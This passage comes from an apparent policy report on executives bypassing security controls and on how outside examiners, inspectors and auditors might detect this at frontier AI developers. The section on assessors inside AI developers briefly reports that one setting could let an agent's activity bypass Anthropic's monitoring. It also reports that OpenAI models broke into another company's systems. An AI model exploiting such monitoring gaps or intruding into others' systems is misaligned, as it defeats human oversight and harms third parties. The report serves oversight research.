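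The courts have not decided whether the copying was lawful. In April 2026 a federal appeals court set aside the earlier order restricting DOGE's access, because the plaintiffs had not shown on the original record that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026)). The majority called the government's admissions "alarming" but considered itself limited to that record. Four days later the trial judge allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents and testimony. The government asked her to reverse this decision and argued in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026) that the agency no longer had a DOGE team. She rejected the request on 26 June (Hollander's *Order* (2026)).

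Other inquiries are also unfinished. In March the inspector general began investigating a second whistleblower's claim that a former DOGE engineer had talked of taking Numident to a new job, with at least one database on a thumb drive. *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (Rep. Larson's office, 2026) reports that the agency said it, the engineer and his employer had strongly refuted the allegation. In July two Democratic senators complained that, only days before the January correction, the agency had assured them its systems were secure (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'*). In November American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for emails about the cloud copy and the thumb drive.

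### Twitter after its change of ownership

Twitter's security staff kept a leader's order from taking full effect. In May 2022, before Musk bought the company, Twitter settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The settlement required it to run a security programme, limit access to users' private information and undergo regular assessments by an outside firm.

Musk took over Twitter in October 2022. That December he invited several outside writers to examine internal records, which they used for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. Musk told staff to give the writers "full access to everything at Twitter" with "no limits at all", according to a February 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Khan wrote that the company first gave the writers laptops and internal accounts, and intended to give them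 more privileges than an average employee had.

Long-serving security employees worried that giving the writers direct access to Twitter's systems would break the FTC's order. They arranged for Twitter's own staff to run the searches instead, and the writers never got direct access. Musk's plan to publish the records still went ahead, and the employees changed only the part that endangered users' private messages and other data.

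The outside assessment played little part in this. Twitter's assessor, Ernst & Young, withdrew in early 2023, and the FTC's staff learned the details by questioning employees under oath. Twitter, by then part of X Corp., accused the FTC of pressing Ernst & Young towards a critical conclusion, and the government disputed the accusation. X Corp. asked a federal court to end or loosen the order, and the court refused in November 2023.

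Khan wrote the letter to a hostile committee to defend the regulator's own investigation, so she had reason to emphasise that the order worked. But the account rests on sworn testimony and explains why the employees acted. They could cite a binding commitment that Musk had no power to waive. Such a commitment helps considerably when an engineer wants to refuse, but what happened at Social Security in March 2025 suggests it isn't always enough. Administrators there restored access a day after a court had prohibited it.

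### FTX's exemption for its sister firm

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange. FTX's software normally closed a customer's losing positions when the customer's collateral ran low, which protected other customers' deposits.

Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial that in 2019 Bankman-Fried had told him and the engineer Nishad Singh to let Alameda's account fall below zero. Alameda used this exemption from FTX's usual limits to withdraw billions of dollars of other customers' money, and its credit line eventually reached about $65 billion.

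Wang and Singh both complied and later pleaded guilty. Because they were cooperating with prosecutors, they had an incentive to blame Bankman-Fried, but a jury convicted him on all seven counts and he received a 25-year sentence. Requiring two engineers to approve every change would probably have made no difference, because the two most senior engineers took part.

Prager Metis audited the accounts of FTX's international exchange and Armanino those of the American one, and both firms issued clean opinions for 2020 and 2021. A clean opinion means the auditor found the accounts fairly stated. It does not certify that the exchange's risk controls apply to every customer. But the auditors had to presume a risk of management override, and the founder's control of both the exchange and one of its largest traders was an obvious reason to look for it.

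In September 2024 the SEC charged Prager Metis with falsely stating that its FTX audits met professional standards. According to the SEC, the firm had not properly considered whether it was competent to do the work and had not understood the extra risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000 for this part of the case without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC did not need to show that a competent auditor would have found the exemption in the code, but an auditor who asked how much Alameda owed the exchange and insisted on seeing Alameda's account would have had a fair chance of finding it.

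### Missed, out of scope or permitted

FTX is the clearest case of auditors failing to check something they should have, because the exemption mattered to the accounts they were examining. Better auditing under the existing rules might have been enough to find it.

Better auditing of the same kind would have helped much less with the copy of Numident, because the agency's procedure allowed the chief information officer to accept the risk. An auditor could have criticised the timing, the missing safeguards or the conflict of interest. The auditor could have called the acceptance itself a violation only if a rule barred any one official from accepting risks above a certain size, or barred everyone from accepting a risk created by their own project.

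Ernst & Young did not finish its assessment of Twitter, so it can't be said to have missed anything. If it had finished, it might have found that the controls worked, since the writers never received direct access. That finding would have been correct, but a reader would also want to know that the owner had ordered staff to ignore the controls.

An audit can miss a bypass because of the dates it covers, as well as the systems it covers. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no evidence that DOGE staff had accessed systems at the National Labor Relations Board between 16 April and 25 July 2025. A whistleblower there had alleged that DOGE took sensitive data, but that allegation, which NPR reported in April 2025, concerned earlier events, so the GAO's finding does not address it.

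The GAO had more success at a Treasury bureau that handles federal payments, where it specifically examined the access of powerful newcomers from DOGE. It found that the bureau had given the DOGE team broad access to three payment systems without fully implementing the necessary controls, and that this had led to a team member failing to secure information properly. The report came out a year after the period it covered.

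### How the bypasses came to light

The three organisations' routine audits did not bring any of these bypasses to public attention.

| Bypass | Began | Became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA: copy of Numident | June 2025 | August 2025 | A senior official's whistleblower complaint |
| SSA: data shared through Cloudflare | March 2025 | January 2026 | The agency's review of records for litigation and audits |
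| SSA: agreement with a political group | March 2025 | January 2026 | An unrelated agency review, then a court filing |
| Twitter: access for outside writers | December 2022 | December 2022 | The writers' articles; sworn testimony later revealed the order |
| FTX: exemption for Alameda | 2019 | Late 2022 | The company's collapse and the regulators' complaints that followed |

Auditors deserve some credit for the discovery in the second row. The agency found the Cloudflare links while gathering records for litigation and audits, though it has not specified which audits. A request for records of everything one group of people had done revealed more than network monitoring had, perhaps because the monitoring was meant to detect outsiders and unauthorised devices.

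In all three organisations, some employees knew about the bypass long before any outsider could have proved it. Cunningham had the risk assessment on his computer, Twitter's security staff had heard the instruction, and Wang and Singh had the code. A private interview with one of them might have revealed the bypass if the person felt safe enough to answer. At FTX, the people who knew had taken part in it, so they might well have lied.

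These cases cannot show how often leaders order a bypass. They are known because somebody complained, sued, investigated or went bankrupt, and nobody can count the orders that stayed secret. Five known bypasses would imply about ten in total if half of all such orders became public, but about 1,000 if only one in 200 did, and the cases give no reason to prefer either figure.

The five cases are also an unusual sample, because three of them happened at one federal agency during a bitter political dispute, while unions were suing and journalists were watching. A private AI developer faces fewer lawsuits over its internal access, and its employees may have signed confidentiality agreements or hold valuable shares in the company. The cases probably also understate how often controls work, because court filings seldom record an engineer talking a chief executive out of a bypass.

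Outside investigators can't easily fill the gap by counting bypasses. In *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), the GAO tried to establish what DOGE teams could access at six other agencies. Four agencies reported access to more than 23 systems but did not supply enough information for the GAO to determine its extent. The other two did not answer questions about which systems the teams could use. According to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026), two agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate. Recording those agencies as having no known bypasses would treat a refusal to answer as evidence that none occurred.

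## Surveys of security exceptions for executives

Leaders can usually get round a control by asking for a security exception, which staff can grant under the organisation's own procedure. In two surveys, about half or more of senior executives said they had asked to bypass a security rule in the past year.

### How an exception works

The Kansas Information Technology Executive Council's *Information Security Exception Policy* (2025) requires an exception to come with other measures that reduce the risk. An agency may ask for an exception because it is about to retire a system, can't apply the rule, or has an alternative that protects at least as well. The system's owner, the agency's chief information officer and the agency's head sign the form, depending on their roles. The chief information security officer for the state's executive branch then grants or denies the request and keeps a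 central register. An exception lasts for up to a year, and an extension requires a new risk assessment.

The security officer who decides on exemptions works outside the agency. If the officer refuses one, the agency can still go ahead as long as it records that it assumes the risk and its head approves in writing. An agency head who wanted an exemption for their own phone could therefore overrule the refusal by signing the approval themselves.

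The University of Texas at Austin, which revised its process for security exceptions in November 2026, requires each request to describe the breach of the rule, how long it will last, the risk, the systems and data affected, and the alternative safeguards. The university's chief information security officer decides whether to approve it. Requests don't have to state who will benefit or whether that person outranks the approver.

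Cal Poly makes exceptions much easier to renew than Kansas does. Under its *IT/Information Security Exception Request Process*, an exception normally lasts a year, after which the technology office asks the manager who requested it to reaffirm the request. The manager has to submit a new request only if conditions have substantially changed.

The paperwork may also hide who wanted the exception. An older US Customs and Border Protection form, the *Waivers And Exceptions Request Form*, labels the space for the requestor's name with the titles of two security posts. If a senior official asked for an exception, the form might name only the security officer who filled it in.

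### Why a documented exception counts as compliance

Security rules need exceptions because some equipment can't meet them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, which covers US defence contractors, is unusually explicit about how to score these cases. An assessor finds each requirement met, not met or not applicable. If the contractor's security plan describes an "enduring exception" and any mitigations, the requirement "shall be assessed as MET". A contractor loses five points for failing to meet one of the most important requirements, but none if it has documented an enduring exception.

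Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a summary by an assessment firm, explains that enduring exceptions are for cases where full compliance isn't feasible, such as medical devices and test equipment. An executive who merely finds typing a login code inconvenient wouldn't qualify, but the assessor would have to read the reason given for the exception to find that out.

According to csf.tools' *CCC-08*, auditors of cloud services should similarly confirm that the organisation's process identifies, documents and approves exceptions "based on explicit operational requirements". A careful auditor could ask which operational requirement the chief executive's exemption serves, but one in a hurry could check only that it was approved.

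### What executives say they ask for

MobileIron, which sold mobile security software, published a survey called *Trouble at the Top* in 2020. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 300 IT decision makers and 50 senior executives that February and March, according to Mobile Helix's *Who is putting security at risk*. The executives came from the UK and the US. Bitdefender's *Executives Bypass Security Protocols* quotes the main question, which asked how many times in the last year they had "requested to bypass one of your organization's security protocols".

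Of the 50 executives, 38 (76%) had asked at least once. The percentages correspond to nine executives who had asked once, 14 who had asked two or three times, seven who had asked up to five times and eight who had asked more than five times. Eleven had never asked, and one didn't know. With a sample this small, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, even if the executives had been chosen at random.

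Most of the requests MobileIron lists sound mundane. Among the executives who had asked for exceptions, 47% wanted network access for an unsupported device, 45% wanted to skip multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 37% wanted to use business data in an unsupported app. Of all the executives surveyed, 68% said that IT security compromised their privacy.

Ivanti's *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023) surveyed a much larger sample of 454 executives, 902 security professionals and 5,202 office workers in nine countries in late 2022. Ivanti reports that 49% of "CXOs", or chief officers of any kind, had requested to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. The report doesn't include the wording of the question, and the two surveys used different samples and countries, so the difference between 76% and 49% is poor evidence that executives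 became more careful.

Both companies sold security products, so they had a commercial reason to publish alarming figures about executives. Ivanti, for example, advises readers to choose security tools that "run silently behind the scenes". It also doesn't explain how it recruited its respondents. The surveys aren't fully independent of each other, because Ivanti bought MobileIron in 2020. They are reasonable evidence that executives commonly ask for exemptions, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

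Neither headline figure measures how many requests succeeded. Ivanti argues that security teams find it hard to refuse executives because executives approve the team's budget and decide who keeps their job. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure it.

Ivanti also asked whether people had opened files they didn't need for their role, which is closer to misuse. About 34% of the executives said they had, compared with about 12% of office workers. But the reasons they could give included opening a file by accident, curiosity, documenting fraud and copying files before leaving the company, so the figure covers both accidents and theft.

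### Evidence from a regulator and from researchers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which doesn't sell security software, surveyed 11 wholesale banks for its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025). It asked how often staff had broken their bank's own rules by using channels that the bank didn't monitor and record. Eight banks reported a total of 178 breaches over 12 months, and three reported none. People at director grade or above, which includes many senior staff who aren't on the board, were involved in 41% of the breaches.

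That share is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the banks' staff are directors or above. They would have broken the rules at nearly three times the rate of other staff if they made up 20% of the workforce, but at the same rate if they made up 41%. HSF Kramer's *Has off channel gone off the boil*, a law firm's commentary, also warns that the mix of grades varies between firms.

The FCA relied on the banks' figures and didn't inspect anyone's phone. It cautions that a high count may reflect good detection, and that a breach of a bank's policy isn't necessarily a breach of FCA rules. Three banks accounted for 131 of the breaches, so the results depend heavily on how those banks look for breaches.

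Aurigemma and Mattson (2017) argued that existing studies of who follows security policies had not accounted for an employee's rank. Balozian, Leidner and Warkentin (2019), in *Managers’ and employees’ differing responses to security approaches*, found signs that junior staff comply more readily if they help to make the policy, whereas senior managers respond better if compliance seems meaningful to them. If that is right, explaining a rule to executives may prevent some requests for exemption, though probably not those from executives who want to hide something.

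### Senior officials' phones and apps

Inspectors general have examined a few senior officials in much more detail than a survey could. In March 2025, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth used the messaging app Signal on his personal phone to send details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group that included a journalist. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) concluded that this broke the department's rules on personal devices and unapproved apps.

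Hegseth replied that he had the authority to decide what was classified and had judged the details safe to share. The inspector general agreed that he had this authority but still found a breach, because the rules on phones and apps also protect unclassified information that isn't public.

Hegseth also asked for access to his personal phone from his secure Pentagon office, where phones are prohibited. His communications staff left the phone outside and connected it by cable to a monitor, keyboard and mouse at his desk. Hegseth and the staff maintained that this complied with the security rules. Officials had removed the equipment by late April 2025, so the inspector general couldn't determine whether it did. Hegseth declined to be interviewed and his office refused access to the phone, which limited the investigation in a way few junior employees could.

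In 2021 the same office found that Brett Goldstein, director of the Defense Digital Service, used an unauthorised app for official business and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates described a perception that people used it to avoid rules on keeping and releasing records. Using it for that reason would be closer to misuse than to convenience, but the perception doesn't prove the motive.

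The department's policy allows exceptions only for emergencies or other critical needs, where official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable and the exception serves the government's interest. Convenience is specifically ruled out. A companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), found that it was unclear who could approve an exception. The main instruction lets the heads of the department's components approve the use of outside apps, while a 2023 memo reserves the final decision for a security officer in the chief information officer's office. That office admitted there was confusion, so an auditor couldn't have been sure whose signature made an exception valid.

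The inspector general recommended special training for senior leaders and an assessment of how widely the department's staff use such apps. The officials responsible for the assessment agreed only to a smaller one.

A properly granted exception can raise doubts too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) let its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, use ChatGPT in 2025 while blocking it for most employees. He had personally requested permission, according to three officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. He reportedly uploaded sensitive but unclassified documents, which set off automated security warnings.

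CISA told MeriTalk that Gottumukkala's use was "short-term and limited" and that the permission came with controls. MeriTalk reported that his last use was in mid-July, but Politico had reported warnings as late as the first week of August. The approval alone can't show whether he stayed within its terms. In a letter to Gottumukkala, Senator Grassley (2026) asked for the reason for the request, the approval records, and the permitted and actual scope of his use, all of which an auditor could also request.

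### Twelve exceptions out of 200

If an organisation had 200 open security exceptions, 12 of them held by executives, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have about a 19% chance of picking none of the executives' exceptions.

Suppose the auditor checks all 200 instead, then reads the emails behind them and interviews the people who handled them.

| What the auditor checks | Executives' 12 | Other 188 |
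|---|---|---|
| The head of security signed it | 12 | 188 |
| The person who benefits asked for it | 9 | 30 |
| The person who benefits is the approver's boss or ranks above that boss | 5 | 0 |
| Renewed at least three times | 8 | 15 |

The signatures show that the organisation tracks its exceptions and that the right person approves them. This is useful because the organisation can't withdraw an exception it has forgotten. But the auditor would find no difference between the executives and everyone else, and would probably report that the process works.

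People responsible for old or unusual equipment requested most of the 188 exceptions, whereas executives requested most of theirs for themselves. The security team proposed the other three, perhaps because an executive's hearing aid needed an unsupported app. The forms alone might not show who requested each exception if an IT manager had filled them all in.

The auditor should also ask who could have refused each exception. For five of them, it was the head of security, who would have been refusing someone with power over their career. Refused requests don't appear on a list of open exceptions, so the auditor needs a separate record of them. Suppose that record shows that the head of security refused 60 of 300 requests from other staff, but none of the 12 from executives. If each executive request had faced the same 20% chance of refusal, all 12 would have been approved only about 7% of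 the time (0.8¹²). That is a reason to ask more questions, though the executives' requests may have been better justified.

Two-thirds of the executives' exceptions had been renewed at least three times, compared with 8% of the others. After three renewals, a supposedly temporary one-year exception is in its fourth year. The auditor should ask whether anyone reassessed the risk at each renewal or only confirmed that the executive still wanted the exception.

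### Convenience and misuse

None of these answers proves that an executive did anything wrong. Suppose four of the 12 exceptions raise all three concerns: the executive requested the exception, outranks the approver and has renewed it repeatedly. Three let executives skip multi-factor authentication, probably for convenience, and the main danger is that an outsider could break into a poorly protected account. The fourth exempts the chief operating officer's database searches from logging because they might reveal confidential plans. An executive who planned to misuse the data could give the same reason as one with a real secret to protect.

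The surveys can't separate these motives either. They measure how common it is for leaders to seek exceptions, but not how often leaders abuse them. If 49% of executives ask to bypass a rule, the share who mean harm could be close to zero or much higher, and neither MobileIron nor Ivanti reports a figure that narrows that range.

To learn more, the auditor would have to examine what executives did while they were exempt. Login records might be enough for the three who skipped multi-factor authentication, but the chief operating officer's searches left no log. A better exception would have kept the log and restricted access to someone such as an independent director. That would have protected the confidential plans, so an executive who still insisted on no log would have had to give another reason.

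## Examinations whose scope is set by a supervisor

A company that hires its own auditor can leave a database out of scope, and the auditor may never learn that the chief operating officer's searches of it aren't logged. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for government agencies, which decide what to examine without needing the company's agreement. The FTC has a private firm do the work, but a legal order specifies what the firm must examine. Financial supervisors also require threat-led penetration tests, but the bank chooses the scenarios.

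### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, employs its own examiners. Banks fund the agency through fees, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat, but no bank can choose its examiner. Federal law lets examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The OCC keeps examiners on site continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The European Central Bank sets the scope and timetable of its on-site inspections in advance, and the bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems.

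US examiners have long rated a bank's technology under four headings, including management. They also rate the management of the whole bank. The criteria regulators adopted in 1996 for the whole-bank rating include whether the board and managers are susceptible to "dominant influence or concentration of authority", and whether they avoid self-dealing. An examiner can therefore criticise a bank because one executive can overrule everyone else, even if that executive has done nothing wrong. The examination report goes to the agency and the bank's board, but banks generally may not publish it, so customers learn little from it.

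Even with these powers, examiners failed to stop years of misconduct at Wells Fargo, where employees under pressure from sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. OCC examiners worked inside the bank throughout. According to the OCC's own April 2017 review, in 2010 they asked the head of retail banking about some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives. She answered that the bank encouraged employees to complain and looked into what they reported. The review found no record that the examiners had checked her answer.

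The regulator eventually took action against the people in charge. In 2020 the former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. In 2023 Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of retail banking, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. An accountant performing a SOC 2 examination has no comparable power over a client's executives.

Examiners found problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get them fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for its peers. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review the following month that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act quickly.

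A supervisor can also narrow its own examinations. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to prioritize material financial risks over shortcomings in process and documentation. An executive's unlogged searches might then get less attention, since they might never cost the bank much money.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at US nuclear power plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two, and in December 2022 there were about 150, according to the NRC. The inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems. They also ask employees about safety concerns and receive their allegations. They report significant problems to NRC managers, who consider whether to take enforcement action.

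A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives resident inspectors at nuclear plants "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The regulation also requires the plant to provide an office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector, according to an older NRC copy. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors sometimes work at weekends, so an executive who wanted a control switched off from Friday to Monday would risk an unannounced visit during that time.

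Plants have disputed how far this access extends. In 1979 an inspector questioned the procedures at Wisconsin Electric's Point Beach plant. In the view of NRC lawyers, a plant could require an escort for visiting inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas, but had to let them go elsewhere alone. An escort may be a reasonable safety measure, but it also shows management what the inspector is interested in.

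Resident inspectors mainly judge the plant and its procedures. Unlike bank examiners, they don't routinely rate executives, though an employee's allegation can draw their attention to a manager. The agency's rule on deliberate misconduct applies to individuals of any rank.

To keep inspectors objective, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant employees, makes them disclose existing relationships, and limits them to seven years at one plant. These rules would not have prevented the delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the agency's staff suspected dangerous cracking in the reactor and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff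 had delayed the shutdown largely to reduce the financial impact on the owner. Officials at headquarters made that decision, and the limits on resident inspectors' friendships and postings don't apply to them.

### Federal Trade Commission orders before and after 2019

Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to get a privacy assessment from an outside firm every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The assessment covered the period in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got access to users' data, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). The privacy group EPIC (2018) puts the number of affected users at 87 million.

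The narrow scope may explain part of this. The Daily Herald reported that PwC's job was to check whether Facebook was following the settlement, not whether it was obeying privacy law. In a letter to the FTC about its acquired companies, Facebook (2018) argued that the order limited what the assessment had to evaluate.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) identifies another weakness, which is that these "audits" were attestations and so relied on management's assertions, as SOC 2 reports do. According to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*, Gray urged the FTC to reject vague and self-selected reporting.

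PwC also gave Google a clean report in 2012. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* recounts that the FTC sued Google that year because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the company bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

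The FTC wrote later orders differently. In 2019 it required Lightyear, which makes software for car dealers, to undergo regular independent evaluations and provide annual certifications, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Assessors under FTC orders must now do their own testing and fact-gathering, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC Now Comes Consent Decree*.

Facebook agreed to new terms in 2019, after the government accused it of violating the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains these terms, which last at least 20 years:

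- Facebook selects the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must be able to approve the choice. Facebook can't remove the assessor without the votes of a majority of the committee.
- The assessor must judge how effectively Facebook carries out every part of its privacy programme, identify gaps, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. No finding may rely primarily on management's assertions.
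- Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material that it can't reasonably claim is legally privileged. If the FTC asks for the assessor's documents, the assessor can't withhold them as confidential.
- The FTC receives each assessment within ten days of its completion. The assessor also meets the committee every quarter, and management must leave for part of the meeting.

The assessor doesn't rate the chief executive, but after each two-year assessment the assessor and the committee privately discuss "any problems or difficulties with management". If an engineer had told the assessor about an instruction to bypass an access limit, the assessor could raise it then. However, the order doesn't require the assessor to ask engineers about such instructions.

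Other provisions restrict Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive and controlling shareholder, more directly. He can't remove the officers who run the privacy programme, and he must certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order. A false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019). He may base the certification on his own knowledge, statements from subordinates and summaries of privacy reviews and incidents. He could therefore honestly sign if a deputy had secretly ordered a bypass, though not if he had ordered it himself.

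It takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes to remove a director from the privacy committee for doing its work in good faith. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes, so he can't do it alone. He can still outvote the other shareholders in director elections, but the board may nominate only candidates recommended by a committee of independent directors.

The first assessment under the new order covered six months and went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the privacy committee, according to Protti's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021). The title of MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* suggests that the assessor found problems. The assessor also wrote that Facebook had "in effect, created a new Privacy Program". Outsiders can't check much of this, because the FTC heavily redacted the public version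 with input from the company and the assessor, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's findings when it proposed tightening its order against Facebook, by then called Meta, whereas journalists had prompted its earlier case against Google. Meta objected, arguing in part that the 2019 settlement had given the FTC relief it could not have won in court (Meta's response to the proposal). If Meta is right, a regulator would need a new law to impose similar terms on an AI developer that had no reason to settle.

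### RAND's study of other sectors

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared US security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence contracting. They could not determine which regime produces the best security, because little data on companies' performance is public. But they found that companies comply less fully when no independent party checks them.

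The health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments under HIPAA, the law that protects medical records. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread noncompliance. Defence contractors could also attest to their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

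Supervisors also had failures. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023. At one point it had 60 investigators for the more than one million organisations covered by HIPAA, or roughly 17,000 each. The department's inspector general also found its audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. The legal authority for its chemical plant programme expired in 2023, so the department can no longer enforce it.

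Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators rarely punish companies. Regulators usually give a company time to correct a problem and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. Allowing time is sensible for an outdated server, but a chief executive who had monitoring turned off for one weekend could have it turned back on well before any deadline.

One of the study's illustrative proposals, SAFE-AI, would create a federal regulator for developers of high-risk models. Its inspectors would visit sites, interview executives as well as engineers, and compare security plans with actual practice. Employees could report violations to the regulator confidentially. The proposal's example of a security goal is to keep sophisticated foreign states from stealing or altering model weights, so the regulator would need to add a goal that covered the developer's own leaders.

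The suggested fines for critical violations start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach the $200 million cap after 38 days. Further delay would not increase the fine, but the regulator could still halt the training of new models.

### Assessors inside AI developers

Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as a developer's own risk staff, usually in the developer's offices. Two pilots took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents its staff use. The employee found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An executive, or an engineer willing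 to follow orders, could have used the same setting.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the company is "unilaterally committing" to host evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access.

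The paper recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and a developer that refused a request for information would have to give a reason. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency if the company's own governance failed.

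The recommended minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend. It doesn't include orders from executives. An evaluator could still find such an order by listing all the activity exempt from monitoring and asking who requested each exemption. But evaluators would have the same access as internal risk staff, so if the chief executive had kept those staff away from certain accounts, the evaluators might not see those accounts either.

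These assessments also differ from bank examinations because the developer has to agree to the terms and can decline to take part. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. The developer chooses the auditor, but the law sets the main question of the audit.

### Objections to outside supervision

Capture is harder to prevent in AI than in nuclear power, because few people understand frontier models and many of those who do have worked for a developer or may want to. Senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock et al. suggest similar waiting periods, rotation, and reviews by colleagues who don't work at the developer. They consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to the industry. Davis-Besse shows that the same precautions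 would have to cover the officials who decide what to do about the findings.

The shortage of experts is a serious problem for some of the work. At OpenAI, the evaluators had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools and had to delegate much of the work to agents that were often unreliable. Checking whether an executive's account is exempt from logging is much easier, and an experienced security auditor could do it. There are also few frontier developers, so few resident inspectors would be needed. Two at each of five companies would be ten people, though they would need specialists to call on.

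Developers reasonably worry that inspectors could leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures such as company-managed laptops, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk than employees, who may be free to join a competitor. But if executives can read the logs of an evaluator's laptop, they can see which accounts the evaluator is investigating, much as a plant manager can learn from an escort what an inspector is examining. The company could let the evaluator's own organisation hold the logs, or release them only to someone outside management.

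The hardest objection to answer is that the government itself might want to misuse the models. Under SAFE-AI, the president would appoint the regulator's five-member board with the Senate's approval. Teams from the National Security Agency or CISA could test developers' defences and report the weaknesses to the regulator. Those reports would help developers fix the weaknesses, but they would also help officials who wanted to take control of a model.

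Experienced regulators also depend on the president for their jobs. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two FTC commissioners who opposed the 2020 Facebook order, and Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A president who wanted to misuse a developer's models could try to install a regulator who wouldn't object.

Restricting inspectors' access would reduce this danger. To investigate an order to bypass a control, they need to see records of access and exceptions and talk privately with staff, but they don't need a copy of the model's weights or an unmonitored account on it.

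## Internal audit that reports to the board

A company can also employ internal auditors, who check its controls and report to the board. They are there all year, so they can get to know the systems better than an accountant who visits for a SOC 2 examination. The company also doesn't have to show its secrets to a government. But internal auditors work for the people whose orders they may have to report.

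### How the standards protect the auditor

The profession responds by making the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, accountable to the board instead of management. The current rules are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors.

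Under these standards, the board approves the audit plan and budget and authorizes the appointment and removal of the audit chief. It works with senior management to give auditors unrestricted access to the data, records, staff and premises they need. It should meet the audit chief at least once a year without management present.

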